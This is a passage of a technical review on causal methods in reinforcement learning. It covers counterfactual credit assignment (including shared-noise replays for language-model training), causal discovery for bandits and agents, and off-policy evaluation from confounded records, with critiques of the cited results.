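An agent can improve its average reward without knowing the true counterfactual for each episode, because the expected difference between two actions is the difference between their average rewards, which experiments can determine. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) uses the rewards of counterfactual episodes as the baseline for a policy gradient. It proves that the average update is correct under any causal model that reproduces the environment's transition probabilities, and that the choice among these models affects only the update's variance.

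It can affect the variance in either direction, as the coin example shows:

| Comparison of X = 1 with X = 0 | Average difference in Y | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Separate coins | 0 | 0.5 |
| Same coin, Y = U | 0 | 0 |
| Same coin, Y = X xor U | 0 | 1 |

Sharing the noise removes all the variance in one model and doubles it in the other. Sharing helps when the noise mostly raises or lowers every action's reward together, and can hurt when the noise changes which action is better.

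Kim and colleagues tested their method on Chrome's dinosaur game, where the player avoids obstacles that appear at random. They trained a world model on ordinary play, then used it to simulate alternative actions. When the model generated new obstacles for each alternative action, the resulting agents hit 7.9% of obstacles on average over 15 runs. When it inferred the noise and kept the obstacles that had really appeared, they hit 3.8%. The 7.9% average had a standard deviation of 14.1 points across runs, so a few failed runs probably account for much of the gap, and the more reliable benefit may be that training fails less often.

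### Replaying a language model's random choices

For a language model, the noise comes from the program that picks each word at random, so a developer can record it instead of inferring it. If that program uses the Gumbel-max method, the developer also knows the model of the noise and doesn't have to assume one. Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) use this in *Same Luck, Different Choice* to train language models that answer questions by searching a fixed set of documents. The usual training method, GRPO, gives every word in an episode the same credit, based on whether the final answer was correct. Their method, TWICE, changes one search query or answer, replays the rest with the same random numbers, and credits the original decision with the difference in outcome. TWICE labels the random numbers by turn and line, so a longer query doesn't shift the numbers used later.

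The variance of this credit is 1 − ρ times what it would be with fresh random numbers, where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. In training, ρ averaged 0.57, which cut the variance by more than half. The table shows results for a model with 3 billion parameters. The last column shows the share of decisions with a real effect that got credit of the wrong sign, judged against 128 extra replays of each decision.

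| Training method | Correct answers, average of seven benchmarks | Text generated, relative to GRPO | Wrong-sign credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4% | 1.0 | 31.8% |
| Replays with fresh random numbers | 41.2% | 1.7 | 20.4% |
| Replays with the same random numbers | 42.7% | 1.7 | 6.9% |

Replaying decisions without shared noise accounts for 3.8 of the 5.3 points gained, and sharing the noise adds the other 1.5. This suggests that the gain comes mainly from replaying, although Surio and colleagues attribute it mainly to the shared noise. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, since GRPO with twice as many episodes reached only 38.1%.

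Other methods for language models use the word "counterfactual" more loosely. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) restarts the model partway through its reasoning and compares the outcomes of different continuations. In *Beyond Uniform Credit*, Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026) hide parts of the reasoning and give more weight to the parts whose absence makes the correct answer less likely. This weighting improved results on school-level maths problems for three models, and reversing the weights made the results worse. Neither method needs to hold the noise of a particular episode fixed.

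Sharing noise is hardest when the environment has randomness the developer doesn't control. When Surio and colleagues randomly replaced 30% of the retrieved passages, ρ fell to 0.36, though TWICE was still 1.7 points better than an earlier method that uses fresh random numbers. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) gives a condition under which sharing the environment's random draws helps language-model agents, and a counterexample to the claim that sharing them always reduces variance.

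## Where the causal diagram comes from and what errors in it cost

Most of the gains proved so far assume that the learner starts with a correct causal diagram. The diagram can come from people who know the system, from statistical tests on recorded data, or from the agent's own experiments. An engineer who knows that a pump feeds a tank can draw an arrow from the pump to the tank without any data. The recombination method also drew on expert knowledge for its robot tasks, in the form of a rule that objects more than 10 cm apart don't interact. But few people can draw a reliable diagram of a system with hundreds of variables, so researchers have tried to automate the work.

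### Why records leave some arrows without a direction

A discovery program that has only records looks for correlations, then checks which of them disappear among cases with the same value of some other variable. This check is called a conditional independence test. In the scurvy example, eating fruit is uncorrelated with scurvy among people with the same vitamin C intake, so the program can leave out a direct arrow from fruit to scurvy.

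Such tests can show that two variables are linked without showing which is the cause. Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1. In one model, a fair coin flip sets X, and Y then takes X's value 90% of the time. In the other, the coin flip sets Y, and X then takes Y's value 90% of the time.

| | If X → Y | If Y → X |
|---|---|---|
| How often each variable is 1 in the record | 50% | 50% |
| How often X and Y agree in the record | 90% | 90% |
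| How often Y is 1 after someone sets X to 1 | 90% | 50% |

The two models produce identical records, so more records would not help tell them apart. Setting X to 1 does distinguish them, and 20 trials give the right answer about 98% of the time. If a hidden common cause is also possible, the learner needs a second experiment that sets Y, because setting X would leave Y at 50% in that case too.

With three variables, records can sometimes reveal which way the arrows point. Suppose rain and a sprinkler both wet a lawn and are otherwise unrelated. They are uncorrelated overall but correlated on days when the lawn is wet, since a wet lawn without rain means the sprinkler was on. If there are no hidden causes, only a diagram with both arrows pointing into the lawn produces this pattern. Time order also settles directions, because the next state can't affect the current one. Methods such as CDL,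 which learns a model of how the state changes, therefore only have to decide which arrows exist.

These tests usually assume faithfulness, which means that effects don't cancel out by coincidence. The taxi example from the section on one-step problems violates this assumption. The passenger's destination affects the driver's turn, but a hidden road closure reverses that turn half the time, so destination and turn are uncorrelated. A program that tested the two for a correlation would wrongly leave out the arrow from destination to turn.

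### Bandits without a given diagram

A bandit learner can run experiments, and it may not need the whole causal diagram. *Causal Discovery for Causal Bandits utilizing Separating Sets* (de Kroon, Belgrave and Mooij, 2020) describes a video game where the player presses a button, an animal appears, and the program awards points that depend on the animal. Suppose button A produces a giraffe and 10 points, and then button B produces a giraffe and 5 points. An ordinary bandit algorithm estimates the value of A as 10 and B as 5. But if the buttons affect the points only through the animal, both rounds are evidence about how many points a giraffe earns, and the better estimate is 7.5 for each button.

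The animal is a separating set, meaning that once the learner knows it, the choice of button gives no further information about the reward. The estimated value of an action is then

Σ (average reward in all rounds with animal s) × (share of this action's rounds with animal s),

where the sum runs over the animals. This estimate is unbiased if the separating set is correct, and its variance is never higher than that of the action's own average. The algorithm searches for separating sets with independence tests, and repeats the search whenever the number of rounds has grown by 25%. It uses the shared estimate only when that gives a narrower confidence interval. The proof shows that its regret bound is the same as that of UCB, the standard algorithm, so any improvement has to show up in experiments.

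De Kroon and colleagues simulated 234 diagrams with four variables each. When their learner used direct tests to find separating sets, it did far better than UCB and also beat Thompson sampling. A more elaborate discovery algorithm detected the true separating sets less reliably. With that algorithm, the learner still beat UCB, but the algorithm's mistakes made it do worse than ordinary Thompson sampling. De Kroon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong separating set biases the estimates, and that the learner may then never settle on the best action.

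Konobeev, Etesami and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Bandits without Graph Learning*, search for the reward's parents instead. If there are no hidden confounders, setting the parents is always the best policy, so the rest of the diagram doesn't matter. When the reward has a single parent, the search works as follows:

1. Pick a candidate variable at random and set it to different values.
2. Record which other variables change and whether the reward changes.
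3. If the reward changes, keep as candidates only the variables that also changed. If it doesn't, drop the chosen variable and everything it affects.
4. Repeat until no candidates remain. The parent is the last chosen variable that changed the reward.

The number of variables the learner has to test depends on the diagram, and Konobeev and colleagues derive an exact formula for the average. For a chain of 1,000 variables with the reward's parent at the start, the average is about 8.5. If the parent has 999 separate children, the learner must test all 1,000 variables, because each child it tests rules out only itself. To find several parents, the learner repeats the search while holding fixed the ones it has already found.

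Suppose there are n variables with K possible values each, the reward has p parents, and the search tests N variables on average. Up to a constant, the search adds at most

N × K^(p+1) × log(nKⁿ/δ) / (smallest effect)²

to cumulative regret, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. The smallest effect is the weakest influence that the search must be able to detect, either on the reward or on another variable. This is a one-off cost that doesn't grow with the number of rounds. Afterwards, the learner runs UCB on the Kᵖ settings of the parents instead of all Kⁿ settings. With ten two-valued variables and two parents, that means 4 settings instead of 1,024.

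Halving the smallest effect quadruples the number of trials the search needs. The learner must also know roughly how small that effect is to decide how many trials to run for each test, and the regret bound holds only for runs in which the search finds the right parents. In simulations on a tree of 20 variables, Konobeev and colleagues found that this method had lower regret than UCB alone. With hidden confounders, even a perfect search could mislead the learner. In the taxi example, the reward's only observed parent is the driver's turn, but dictating the turn is a mistake.

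### Improving the diagram while acting

In many-step problems, an agent can keep correcting its causal diagram as it works. In *Learning by Doing*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a simulated communications network with 50 devices and 18 types of alarm, in which one fault sets off others. At each step, the agent picks one of the 900 combinations of device and alarm to repair, aiming to clear all the alarms quickly.

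Each repair is an intervention, so it changes only alarms further down the causal chain. The agent compares what followed the repair with what its model predicts would have happened without it. It uses the differences to infer which alarms influence which, then removes any arrow that doesn't improve the model's fit enough. The policy may choose only among the alarms that the current diagram marks as likely root causes. Better diagrams should therefore lead to better repairs, which provide more data for the diagram.

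The table shows results for the version built on the PPO algorithm. The F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect diagram, combines precision (the share of the program's arrows that are real) and recall (the share of real arrows that the program found).

| Starting diagram | F1 at the start | F1 after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from 2,000 recorded alarms | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Random | 0.19 | 0.84 |

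The random starting diagram was clearly poor by any of its reported figures, although an F1 of 0.19 is inconsistent with precision and recall of 0.13 each. The agent's own experiments made up for this completely. The main fault in the diagram built from records was missing arrows, and learning raised its recall from 54% to 83%.

All three algorithms that Cai and colleagues tried learned faster and needed fewer repairs with the method than without it. However, restricting the agent to root causes also gives it the right strategy for this task, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from that rather than from the learned diagram. The method also assumes no hidden confounders, and the researchers tested it only in their own simulator.

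Cai and colleagues also prove a limit on how much value a policy loses when its diagram is wrong:

loss ≤ R_max / (1 − γ)² × (actions that only one diagram allows + actions that both allow),

where R_max is the largest possible reward and γ the discount factor. This bound is too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.9, it is at least 100 R_max whenever the true and learned diagrams allow any action at all, but no two policies can differ in value by more than 20 R_max. It doesn't fall to zero for a perfect diagram either.

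### When the agent sees only pixels

The alarm agent is given a list of variables, whereas a robot with a camera first has to find them in the image. *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ke, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) tests neural networks on this problem in two toy worlds. In one, heavier blocks push lighter ones. In the other, changing an object's colour can change the colours of others, according to a causal diagram the experimenter chooses. Most of the networks don't produce an explicit diagram, so the study evaluates them by how well they predict the results of random interventions and how useful they are for planning.

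Networks with a separate module for each object generally did best, but they performed poorly on larger diagrams. On predictions ten steps ahead, they scored over 90 out of 100 with three blocks and only about 50 with five. Three blocks form 3 pairs that can interact, and five form 10. Long chains of cause and effect were also harder than direct effects between pairs.

Models that predicted well often didn't lead to good decisions. In the block world, most models predicted fairly well, yet agents that planned with them did only slightly better than a random policy, especially with more blocks. The networks date from 2021, and newer ones would probably score higher, but this gap is still a reason to test a learned causal model on the task itself, as Ke and colleagues recommend.

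### Too few data, or too little variety

Even when the variables are known, an agent's records may not contain enough information. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) compared two discovery algorithms on games of noughts and crosses, PC, which treats all data points as independent, and PCMCI, which is designed for time series. The players followed an expert strategy but sometimes moved at random. PCMCI's error fell quickly, even with only 100 games and a quarter of the moves random. PC failed with ten games and still made some errors with a million games of entirely random moves.

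Collecting more games does little to make up for a lack of variety. When both players follow the expert strategy exactly, every game is a draw and many positions never occur. Ghosh also tested three tasks in which agents must coordinate, such as passing each other in a narrow corridor. Both algorithms, PC and PCMCI, made fewer errors in the diagram in almost every comparison as the share of random actions rose. PC often looked better than PCMCI in these tasks, which Ghosh attributes to the experimental design. The evidence therefore supports using varied data more strongly than it supports either algorithm.

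The reason is that Schulte and Poupart's lemma requires every action to occur sometimes in every situation. Ghosh derives a bound on a world model's error in which the part due to limited data shrinks as √(Nσ) grows, where N is the number of transitions and σ is the share of random actions. By this bound, a dataset with 1% random actions must be 25 times as large as one with 25% to limit that part of the error equally. Random actions can also disrupt the coordination that the model is supposed to learn about, as they did in the corridor.

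Across Ghosh's models, those with better diagrams also tended to predict better when the agents behaved in unfamiliar ways (rank correlation 0.62), but this was because training with more random actions improved both. The correlation disappeared among models trained with the same share of random actions, and a network without a diagram generally predicted about as well from the same data. The diagram did help in some harder cases. In a stretched version of a two-door task, where agents saw only part of the room, the model with a diagram had about half the error of the one without.

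### Missing arrows and superfluous ones

A missing arrow in the diagram can leave the learner's estimates permanently wrong, whereas a superfluous arrow only slows learning. Suppose button A in the video game also adds points directly, so that a giraffe is worth 10 points after A and 5 after B. A learner whose diagram lacks the arrow from button to points pools the data from both buttons. If it uses them equally often, it values a giraffe at 7.5 points after either button, however long it plays. If instead the buttons have no direct effect but the diagram includes the arrow, the learner keeps a separate average for each button. These averages are correct but take more rounds to estimate. In a factored Markov decision process with two-valued variables, each superfluous parent of a variable doubles the number of probabilities to learn for that variable.

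The same holds for the two-headed arrows that mark hidden common causes. In the taxi diagram, a learner that omits the arrow between the driver's turn and the outcome will only try dictating the turn. Lee and Bareinboim simulated a diagram with this structure. Setting every variable, which earns the same rewards as setting only the turn, led to about 17 times the regret of using the correct list of actions. A superfluous two-headed arrow between the destination and the outcome would add one action to that list, and including that action raised regret by only a third.

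Ghosh measured the effect of errors in world models by giving the same networks different masks, which control how much of each input a network can use. The corrupted masks weakened 30% of the inputs' settings and reversed another 30%. This raised the typical prediction error by 14% to 48% in five of six test conditions. In the sixth, a navigation task with partial observation, the detailed results show the error rising about 51-fold, though the paper's summary gives 17.9-fold as the worst case. In all six conditions, prediction error was higher with the corrupted mask than with no mask.

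Reversing a setting can either hide a relevant input or reveal an irrelevant one, so this experiment doesn't fully separate the two errors. The navigation task comes closest to separating them. Its discovered masks let through 98% of the inputs, though only about 40% were relevant. Replacing these masks with the true ones reduced the error by only 10% to 25%, so the irrelevant inputs had done little harm. Because the discovered masks let through almost every input, nearly all the reversals in the corrupted masks hid an input.

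When data are scarce, independence tests tend to miss weak dependences, so the program drops arrows that belong in the diagram, which is the more harmful mistake. A designer with little data should therefore set the test's threshold so that doubtful arrows stay in.

Extra arrows can still do harm outside the training conditions, as with the robot that relied on a clock to predict a door. Allowing for a hidden common cause can also make an effect impossible to identify from records, as in the clinic example.

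### Causal strategies without a diagram

An agent can also learn to investigate causes without being given a diagram or a discovery algorithm. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network with a memory that was trained on thousands of small causal puzzles. Each puzzle had five variables, one of them hidden, with random links between them. The agent had four steps to investigate before the environment forced one variable down to −5. It then had to pick the variable it expected to have the highest value, and its reward was the value of the variable it picked. The network was tested, with its weights fixed, on 408 diagrams whose structure had not appeared in training.

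One version of the agent could only observe, so it could ask to see a case where a chosen variable happened to equal 5 but couldn't set the variable. It still earned more reward than the best strategy based on correlations alone, which used the exact correlations. The advantage appeared only when the variable that the environment forced to a value had a cause of its own. If X raises Y and the environment forces Y down, the correlation suggests that X is low too, but forcing Y has no effect on X.

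A second version could set variables itself. It did only slightly better than the first overall, but clearly better when the hidden variable confounded the variable that the environment forced. A third version answered hindsight questions and had an advantage when the noise determined the answer. All three chose more useful tests than agents that picked tests at random.

*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) treats this result as evidence that a network can develop such reasoning internally when its training problems reward it. Designers can also build the reasoning in, and the paper gives the example of an agent with an added ability to plan by imagining future steps. Together with Ghosh's diagram-free network, these results weaken the case for explicit diagrams in agents that can train on plenty of varied experience. A later section covers proofs that agents that adapt well enough must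 have learned some form of causal model.

But Dasgupta and colleagues could train their agent only because they could generate thousands of systems whose diagrams they knew. Hospitals and factories rarely have a simulator that can do this. Training took ten million steps, and the test puzzles came from the same family as the training puzzles. The trained network also doesn't show which causal links it relies on, so an expert can't check it for a missing arrow as they could with a diagram.

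## Learning from records when a hidden factor drove the choices

A hospital without a simulator can use its own records to estimate how much reward a new policy would earn, without running it. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. Most work on confounded records is about evaluation, because anyone who can evaluate policies can also choose the best of them. A randomised trial would be more reliable but is often unethical or too expensive. Bareinboim and colleagues cite a median cost of $41,117 per patient in trials of drugs approved in the United States in 2015 and 2016.

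### Reweighting the record

The usual method, inverse propensity weighting, makes the record resemble the data that the new policy would have produced. The clinic from the first section gave treatment 0 to 20% of its patients. To estimate the recovery rate if everyone got treatment 0, the method counts each of these patients five times and ignores the rest. When a record has several steps, the weights multiply:

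value of π = average over records of [total reward × π(x₁ | s₁)/P(x₁ | history) × π(x₂ | s₂)/P(x₂ | history) × …].

Here π(x | s) is the probability that the new policy takes the recorded action, and P(x | history) is how often the behaviour policy took that action after the same recorded history.

None of the clinic's patients on treatment 0 recovered, so the estimate is 0, although the true rate is 0.4. The method corrects for how often the physician used each treatment, but not for the hidden reason some patients got it. Dynamic programming, which fits value functions to the record and works backwards from the last step, gives the same wrong estimate.

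Both methods need the same two conditions as Schulte and Poupart's lemma. First, the record must contain every direct cause of each action, an assumption called no unobserved confounding. Second, the behaviour policy must sometimes have taken each action in every recorded situation. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that nobody can test for unobserved confounding in practice.

Long records make the estimate unreliable even when both conditions hold. If the behaviour policy chose between two actions by coin flip, only about one record in a million matches a fixed plan of 20 actions. The estimate then depends on a few records with very large weights.

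### When the recorded variables are enough

A hidden cause of an action causes a problem only if it is also connected to the reward by a route that the recorded variables don't block. The sequential back-door criterion uses the causal diagram to check for such routes. A back-door path runs from an action to the reward and starts with an arrow into the action. Conditioning on a cause along the path blocks the path. A common effect of two variables on the path also blocks it, unless the learner conditions on that effect. For each action, the learner assumes that later actions follow the new policy and checks whether the earlier actions and observations block every back-door path. If they do for every action, reweighting gives the right answer.

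Bareinboim and colleagues give a two-stage example, which we can read as two visits to a doctor. Each visit has a test and then a treatment, each coded 0 or 1. Patients recover 90% of the time if the second treatment differs from the first test result, and 10% of the time otherwise. (The printed equation uses the first treatment instead of the second, but the paper's probability table and final answer fit only the second.) One hidden factor affects the first test and treatment, and another affects the second test and treatment.

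The assumption of no unobserved confounding therefore fails at both visits. But the first hidden factor can affect recovery only through the first test, which is recorded, and the second test has no effect on recovery. The criterion still holds, so the learner can use reweighting.

Suppose the new policy makes the first treatment equal to the first test result and the second treatment its opposite. Patients whose treatments happened to follow this policy and who recovered make up 0.2025 of the record (first test 0) plus 0.0225 (first test 1). Each pair of treatments had a probability of 1/4, so these patients get a weight of 4:

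4 × (0.2025 + 0.0225) = 0.9.

This is the policy's true value, while patients in the record recovered only half the time. The example is easier than its diagram suggests. Each recorded treatment also depends on a fair coin flip, which completely masks the hidden factor's influence and makes the doctor's choices effectively random. The theorem also covers doctors whose choices follow the hidden factors.

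### Going through an intermediate variable

In the front-door method, a back-door path stays open, but the learner can observe how the action produces its effect. Suppose a drug helps only by bringing blood pressure down to a target. Doctors give it to half of their patients, mostly severe cases, and the record omits severity. The drug group reaches the target 80% of the time and the other group 20%. The recovery rates in the record are:

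| | Target reached | Target not reached |
|---|---|---|
| Got the drug | 58% | 18% |
| Did not get the drug | 82% | 42% |
| Average of the two groups | 70% | 30% |

Overall, exactly 50% of each group recovered, so the drug looks useless. The front-door formula gives a different answer. With X for the drug, W for reaching the target and Y for recovery, the derivation has three steps:

1. Nothing confounds the drug and blood pressure, so P(w | do(x)) = P(w | x).
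2. Severity is connected to blood pressure only through the drug. Comparing patients with the same drug status therefore isolates the effect of blood pressure, and averaging over drug status gives E(Y | do(w)) = Σ E(Y | w, x′) P(x′).
3. The drug affects recovery only through blood pressure, so the learner can chain the two effects:

E(Y | do(x)) = Σ P(w | x) Σ E(Y | w, x′) P(x′),

where the outer sum runs over w and the inner one over x′. Giving everyone the drug would lead to a recovery rate of 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%. Giving it to nobody would lead to 38%.

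The method fails if the drug has a side effect that directly affects recovery, or if severity also affects blood pressure. Severity probably would affect blood pressure in a real hospital, so the assumptions are demanding.

Each step of the derivation applies ordinary probability or one of the three rules of Pearl's do-calculus. These rules state when a learner can ignore an observation, treat an action as an observation, or ignore an action. Bareinboim and colleagues report that the rules are complete, so if a causal effect can't be derived with them, no formula can compute it from the recorded data. Efficient algorithms can search for the formula.

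With many steps, the learner generally needs a way to correct for the hidden factor at every confounded action. The formulas also average over combinations of earlier values, so more steps leave less data for each combination.

### Two noisy signs of the hidden factor

The record may also contain proxies, which are noisy signs of the hidden factor. A single proxy is not enough in general, because the learner doesn't know how noisy it is. Two proxies can be enough if they are related only through the hidden factor.

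Suppose each illness is either severe or mild, doctors mostly treat severe cases, and every patient has an earlier test and a current blood test. Among treated patients, the record shows:

| Earlier test | Positive blood test | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 65% | 60% |
| Good | 35% | 80% |

The two groups differ in their share of severe cases, and both the positive test rate and the recovery rate change in proportion to that share. The two groups therefore lie on a straight line, along which recovery falls two points for every three-point rise in positive tests. If 38% of all the clinic's patients test positive, the line gives a recovery rate of 78% for treating everyone. Treated patients would have a raw recovery rate of only 62% if nine tenths of them had a bad earlier test.

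The line assigns a value of about 0.37 to a positive test and 1.03 to a negative one. A function like this is called a bridge function. Its values don't have to be possible recovery rates, but their average over all patients is the right answer.

If the blood test were very weak, with the groups testing positive 51% and 49% of the time, the line would be so steep that a one-point error in the clinic's overall positive rate would move the estimate by ten points.

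The doctors' choices must also not depend on the blood test itself. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Episodic Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes under Non-Parametric Models* (2022) gives the formal condition for many-step problems. A proxy such as the blood test must depend on the hidden factor, but given that factor and the recorded state, it must be independent of the action and the previous state. Nobody can confirm this independence from the records, because they don't contain the hidden factor.

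### Proxies from earlier and later observations

Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, showed that a many-step record can supply both proxies, because the previous and current observations are two views of the same hidden state. The method requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states. For every action, the matrix of probabilities of each current observation given each previous one must also be invertible. With two possible observations, this means that the current observation must depend on the previous one. The method therefore fails if the hidden state is drawn afresh at each step.

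A version of the method was tested on simulated medical data in which the doctor's mood and her impression of the patient's appearance influenced both treatment and reward. The learner had only noisy signs of these factors, like those a doctor's notes might contain. In a typical environment, the error of ordinary reweighting grew as the hidden factors' influence rose from 0 to 1. Above 0.3, reweighting rated the new policy higher than the doctor's, although the new policy was worse. The proxy estimate, which uses the noisy signs, stayed accurate.

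Tennenholtz and colleagues also searched for environments where their method had no clear advantage. In one, its estimates became erratic because the tables were nearly non-invertible. In another, reweighting happened to be unbiased despite the confounding. Each test used ten million records of only four steps, and the patient's state, the hidden factors and their signs each had two yes-or-no features. A hospital would have far fewer records for such a small problem.

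The formula is harder to estimate from longer records because it sums over every possible sequence of observations and actions, and multiplies together the inverses of estimated tables, one for each step. In *Proximal Reinforcement Learning*, Bennett and Kallus (2021) extend the formula to continuous observations and find that a direct estimate would have to average over combinations of separate records. With a thousand records and four steps, there could be 10¹² combinations.

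They therefore developed a method that averages over the records themselves. At each step, it uses one bridge function in place of the usual weights and another in place of the value function. The choice of proxies limits what the new policy can use:

| First proxy | Second proxy | What the new policy can use |
|---|---|---|
| Previous observation, action and reward | Current observation | Current observation |
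| Observation from k steps ago | Current observation | The last k steps |
| Part of the current observation | The rest of it | Everything except the first proxy |

The last option suits records that contain information the policy won't have later, such as readings from an expensive sensor. In the second option, a larger k gives the policy a longer memory, but observations far apart in time are only weakly related, so the bridge functions are harder to estimate. The method still multiplies weights across steps, and a record drops out of the weighted terms once its action differs from the new policy's. Bennett and Kallus tested the method on a toy problem and a sepsis simulator.

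### Something that changed only the action

An instrument is a variable that affects the action and is connected to the outcome only through that action. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of an airline whose prices and sales both rise in the holiday season. A learner could wrongly conclude that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs can serve as an instrument because they change ticket prices without changing how many people want to fly.

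Suppose a rise in fuel costs adds $10 to the ticket price and the airline then sells 200 fewer tickets. If the relationship between price and sales is a straight line, each extra dollar reduces sales by 20 tickets. If the relationship is curved, the learner looks for a function f of the price such that sales minus f(price) averages zero at every level of fuel costs.

Shao acknowledges that such assumptions are strong and may not hold in real data. Fuel costs could fail as an instrument because they also make driving more expensive, which might lead more people to fly. An instrument that barely changes the action causes the same instability as a weak proxy.

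According to Bennett and Kallus, Liao and colleagues extended the use of instruments in 2021 to many-step evaluation with hidden factors that are redrawn at each step. In that case, past and current observations can't serve as the two proxies.

### An interval instead of a single estimate

If none of these conditions holds, the record still gives a causal bound. In the clinic, the 20% of patients who got treatment 0 all failed to recover. The other 80% might all have recovered on it, or none of them might have, so its true recovery rate lies between 0 and 0.8. The same reasoning gives 0.1 to 0.3 for treatment 1. These intervals overlap, so they don't show which treatment is better, but a later section shows how they can still speed up experiments.

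An analyst can get narrower intervals by assuming a limit on the hidden factor's influence. A common assumption is that, among patients with the same recorded data, it changes the odds of treatment by at most a factor of Γ. If Γ is 1, there is no confounding. Suppose half of a hospital's patients got a treatment, and 60% of them recovered, compared with 50% of the others. With Γ = 2, the recovery rate if everyone got the treatment lies between 45% and 70%, and the rate if nobody did lies between 37.5% and 62.5%.

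The uncertainty multiplies with each decision. In this example, the correct weight for a single decision is between 0.75 and 1.5 times the weight the analyst would calculate. Over ten such decisions, the correct weight could be between about 1/18 and 58 times the calculated one, so the intervals can become too wide to be useful.

According to Bennett and Kallus, two 2020 papers study intervals under stricter limits on the hidden factor. Namkoong and colleagues assume it affects only one decision in the sequence. Kallus and Zhou allow it at every step but assume it is "memoryless", meaning it carries no information from one step to the next. *Off-policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Latent Confounders* (2020) assumes enough about the form of the confounding to get a single estimate rather than an interval.

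### Learning Atari games from a better-informed player

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the lower end of such an interval to train a neural network. They change the Bellman equation so that it assumes the worst about anything the record doesn't show:

Q(s, x) = P(x | s) × [recorded reward + γ × recorded future value] + P(not x | s) × [lowest possible reward + γ × value of the worst next state].

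Here P(x | s) is how often the demonstrator, the player whose games the learner watches, took action x in state s. The result is never higher than the true value of taking that action and then following the best policy. Their algorithm, Causal-DQN, builds this equation into the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method for learning Atari games from the screen.

The action with the highest guaranteed minimum can still be the wrong choice. In the clinic, this equation gives a minimum of 0 for treatment 0 and 0.1 for treatment 1, so a cautious learner would pick treatment 1, which is worse. The guarantee also weakens as the number of steps grows. If the demonstrator takes the learner's preferred action 90% of the time, the record determines only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the calculation after 20 steps, and worst-case assumptions determine the rest.

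Li and colleagues tested Causal-DQN on 12 Atari games. The demonstrator saw the whole screen, but the learners saw only part of it. In Pong, for example, they couldn't see the opponent. The demonstrator tended to hit the ball to the centre when the opponent was stuck in a corner, which made centre shots look better than they are. The table shows average scores over five runs of a million steps each. The mean over all 12 games is scaled so that random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1.

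| Game | Demonstrator | DQN playing for itself | DQN using the demonstrator's games | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 131.2 |
| Seaquest | 1,412 | 237 | 282 | 980 |
| Road Runner | 16,561 | 1,154 | 1,168 | 27,414 |
| Mean of all 12 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 1.04 |

Causal-DQN beat both standard versions in every game and beat the demonstrator in seven. Li and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator may have relied on misleading details on the screen.

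The gain is large, but confounding probably explains little of it. The DQN that played for itself had no confounding to correct, as Schulte and Poupart's lemma implies, yet it did almost as badly as the one that used the demonstrator's games. Li and colleagues report that it usually began to improve only after about three million steps, so a million steps was too few.

Causal-DQN learned from the demonstrator's games, and its update gives a worst-case value to every action the demonstrator didn't take. This pushes it towards copying a strong player. The main comparison doesn't include a program that just imitates the demonstrator's most common action, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from copying.

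The games also suited the method. Li and colleagues hid parts of the screen that the demonstrator paid attention to, which guaranteed a confounder. In Pong, they chose parts that a player doesn't need to win. They also kept collecting new games from the demonstrator while training Causal-DQN, whereas a hospital has a fixed set of records.

### A noisy hint about the right decision

da Costa Cunha and colleagues tested a simpler approach in their 2025 survey, on three simulated one-step decisions: a drug dose, a price and a bid for an advert. In each, a hidden number U between 0 and 1 determines the best action. The best dose, for example, is 1 − U, where U is the patient's sensitivity to the drug. The behaviour policy acted on a biased estimate of U. The record also contained an unbiased proxy for U with a typical error of about 0.1.

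A policy that used the proxy earned an average reward of 0.712, compared with 0.432 for one that didn't. The error in predicting rewards fell from about 0.39 to 0.20. But even with the proxy, the correlation between predicted and actual rewards was only about 0.17.

The survey presents the method as a causal adjustment for confounding, but only one of the two policies had the proxy. The proxy nearly reveals the best action, so it would be useful even without confounding. A fair test would give the same proxy to an ordinary learner as an extra input. The method treats the proxy as if it were the hidden factor and doesn't use a second proxy to correct for noise in the first.

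### What real medical records can confirm

Researchers can check an estimate in a simulator by running the new policy, but they usually can't do that with hospital records. For example, no patient had followed Lu and colleagues' sepsis policy.

Analysts can still check some of the conditions against the records. They can count how often doctors chose each treatment in each recorded situation, which shows where an estimate rests on little data. They can also test whether two proxies are related strongly enough to be useful, or whether an instrument changed the treatment.

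A method could correctly predict the outcomes of the doctors' own policy and still be badly wrong about a new one, because hidden factors can bias estimates for a new policy but don't bias the evaluation of a policy from its own records. Comparing the method's estimates with a randomised trial of the same treatments would be a much stronger test, provided the trial's patients are similar. A later section covers the separate problem of differences between populations.

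Without a trial, an analyst can at least report how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change the conclusion. In the earlier example, where 60% of treated patients and 50% of the others recovered, the two intervals meet at Γ = 1.25. A hidden factor that changed the odds of treatment by a quarter could therefore account for the ten-point difference. A doctor who can see how frail a patient is might easily change the odds by more than that.

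## Using confounded records to speed up online learning

Confounded records often can't show which of two treatments is better, but a clinic that can also run trials may use the records to decide which trials to skip. Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim proposed a way to do this in *Transfer Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2017), and Bareinboim and colleagues restate it using the clinic example from the first section. The main danger is negative transfer, in which prior data make learning slower or worse than it would be without them.

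### The upper-confidence-bound rule

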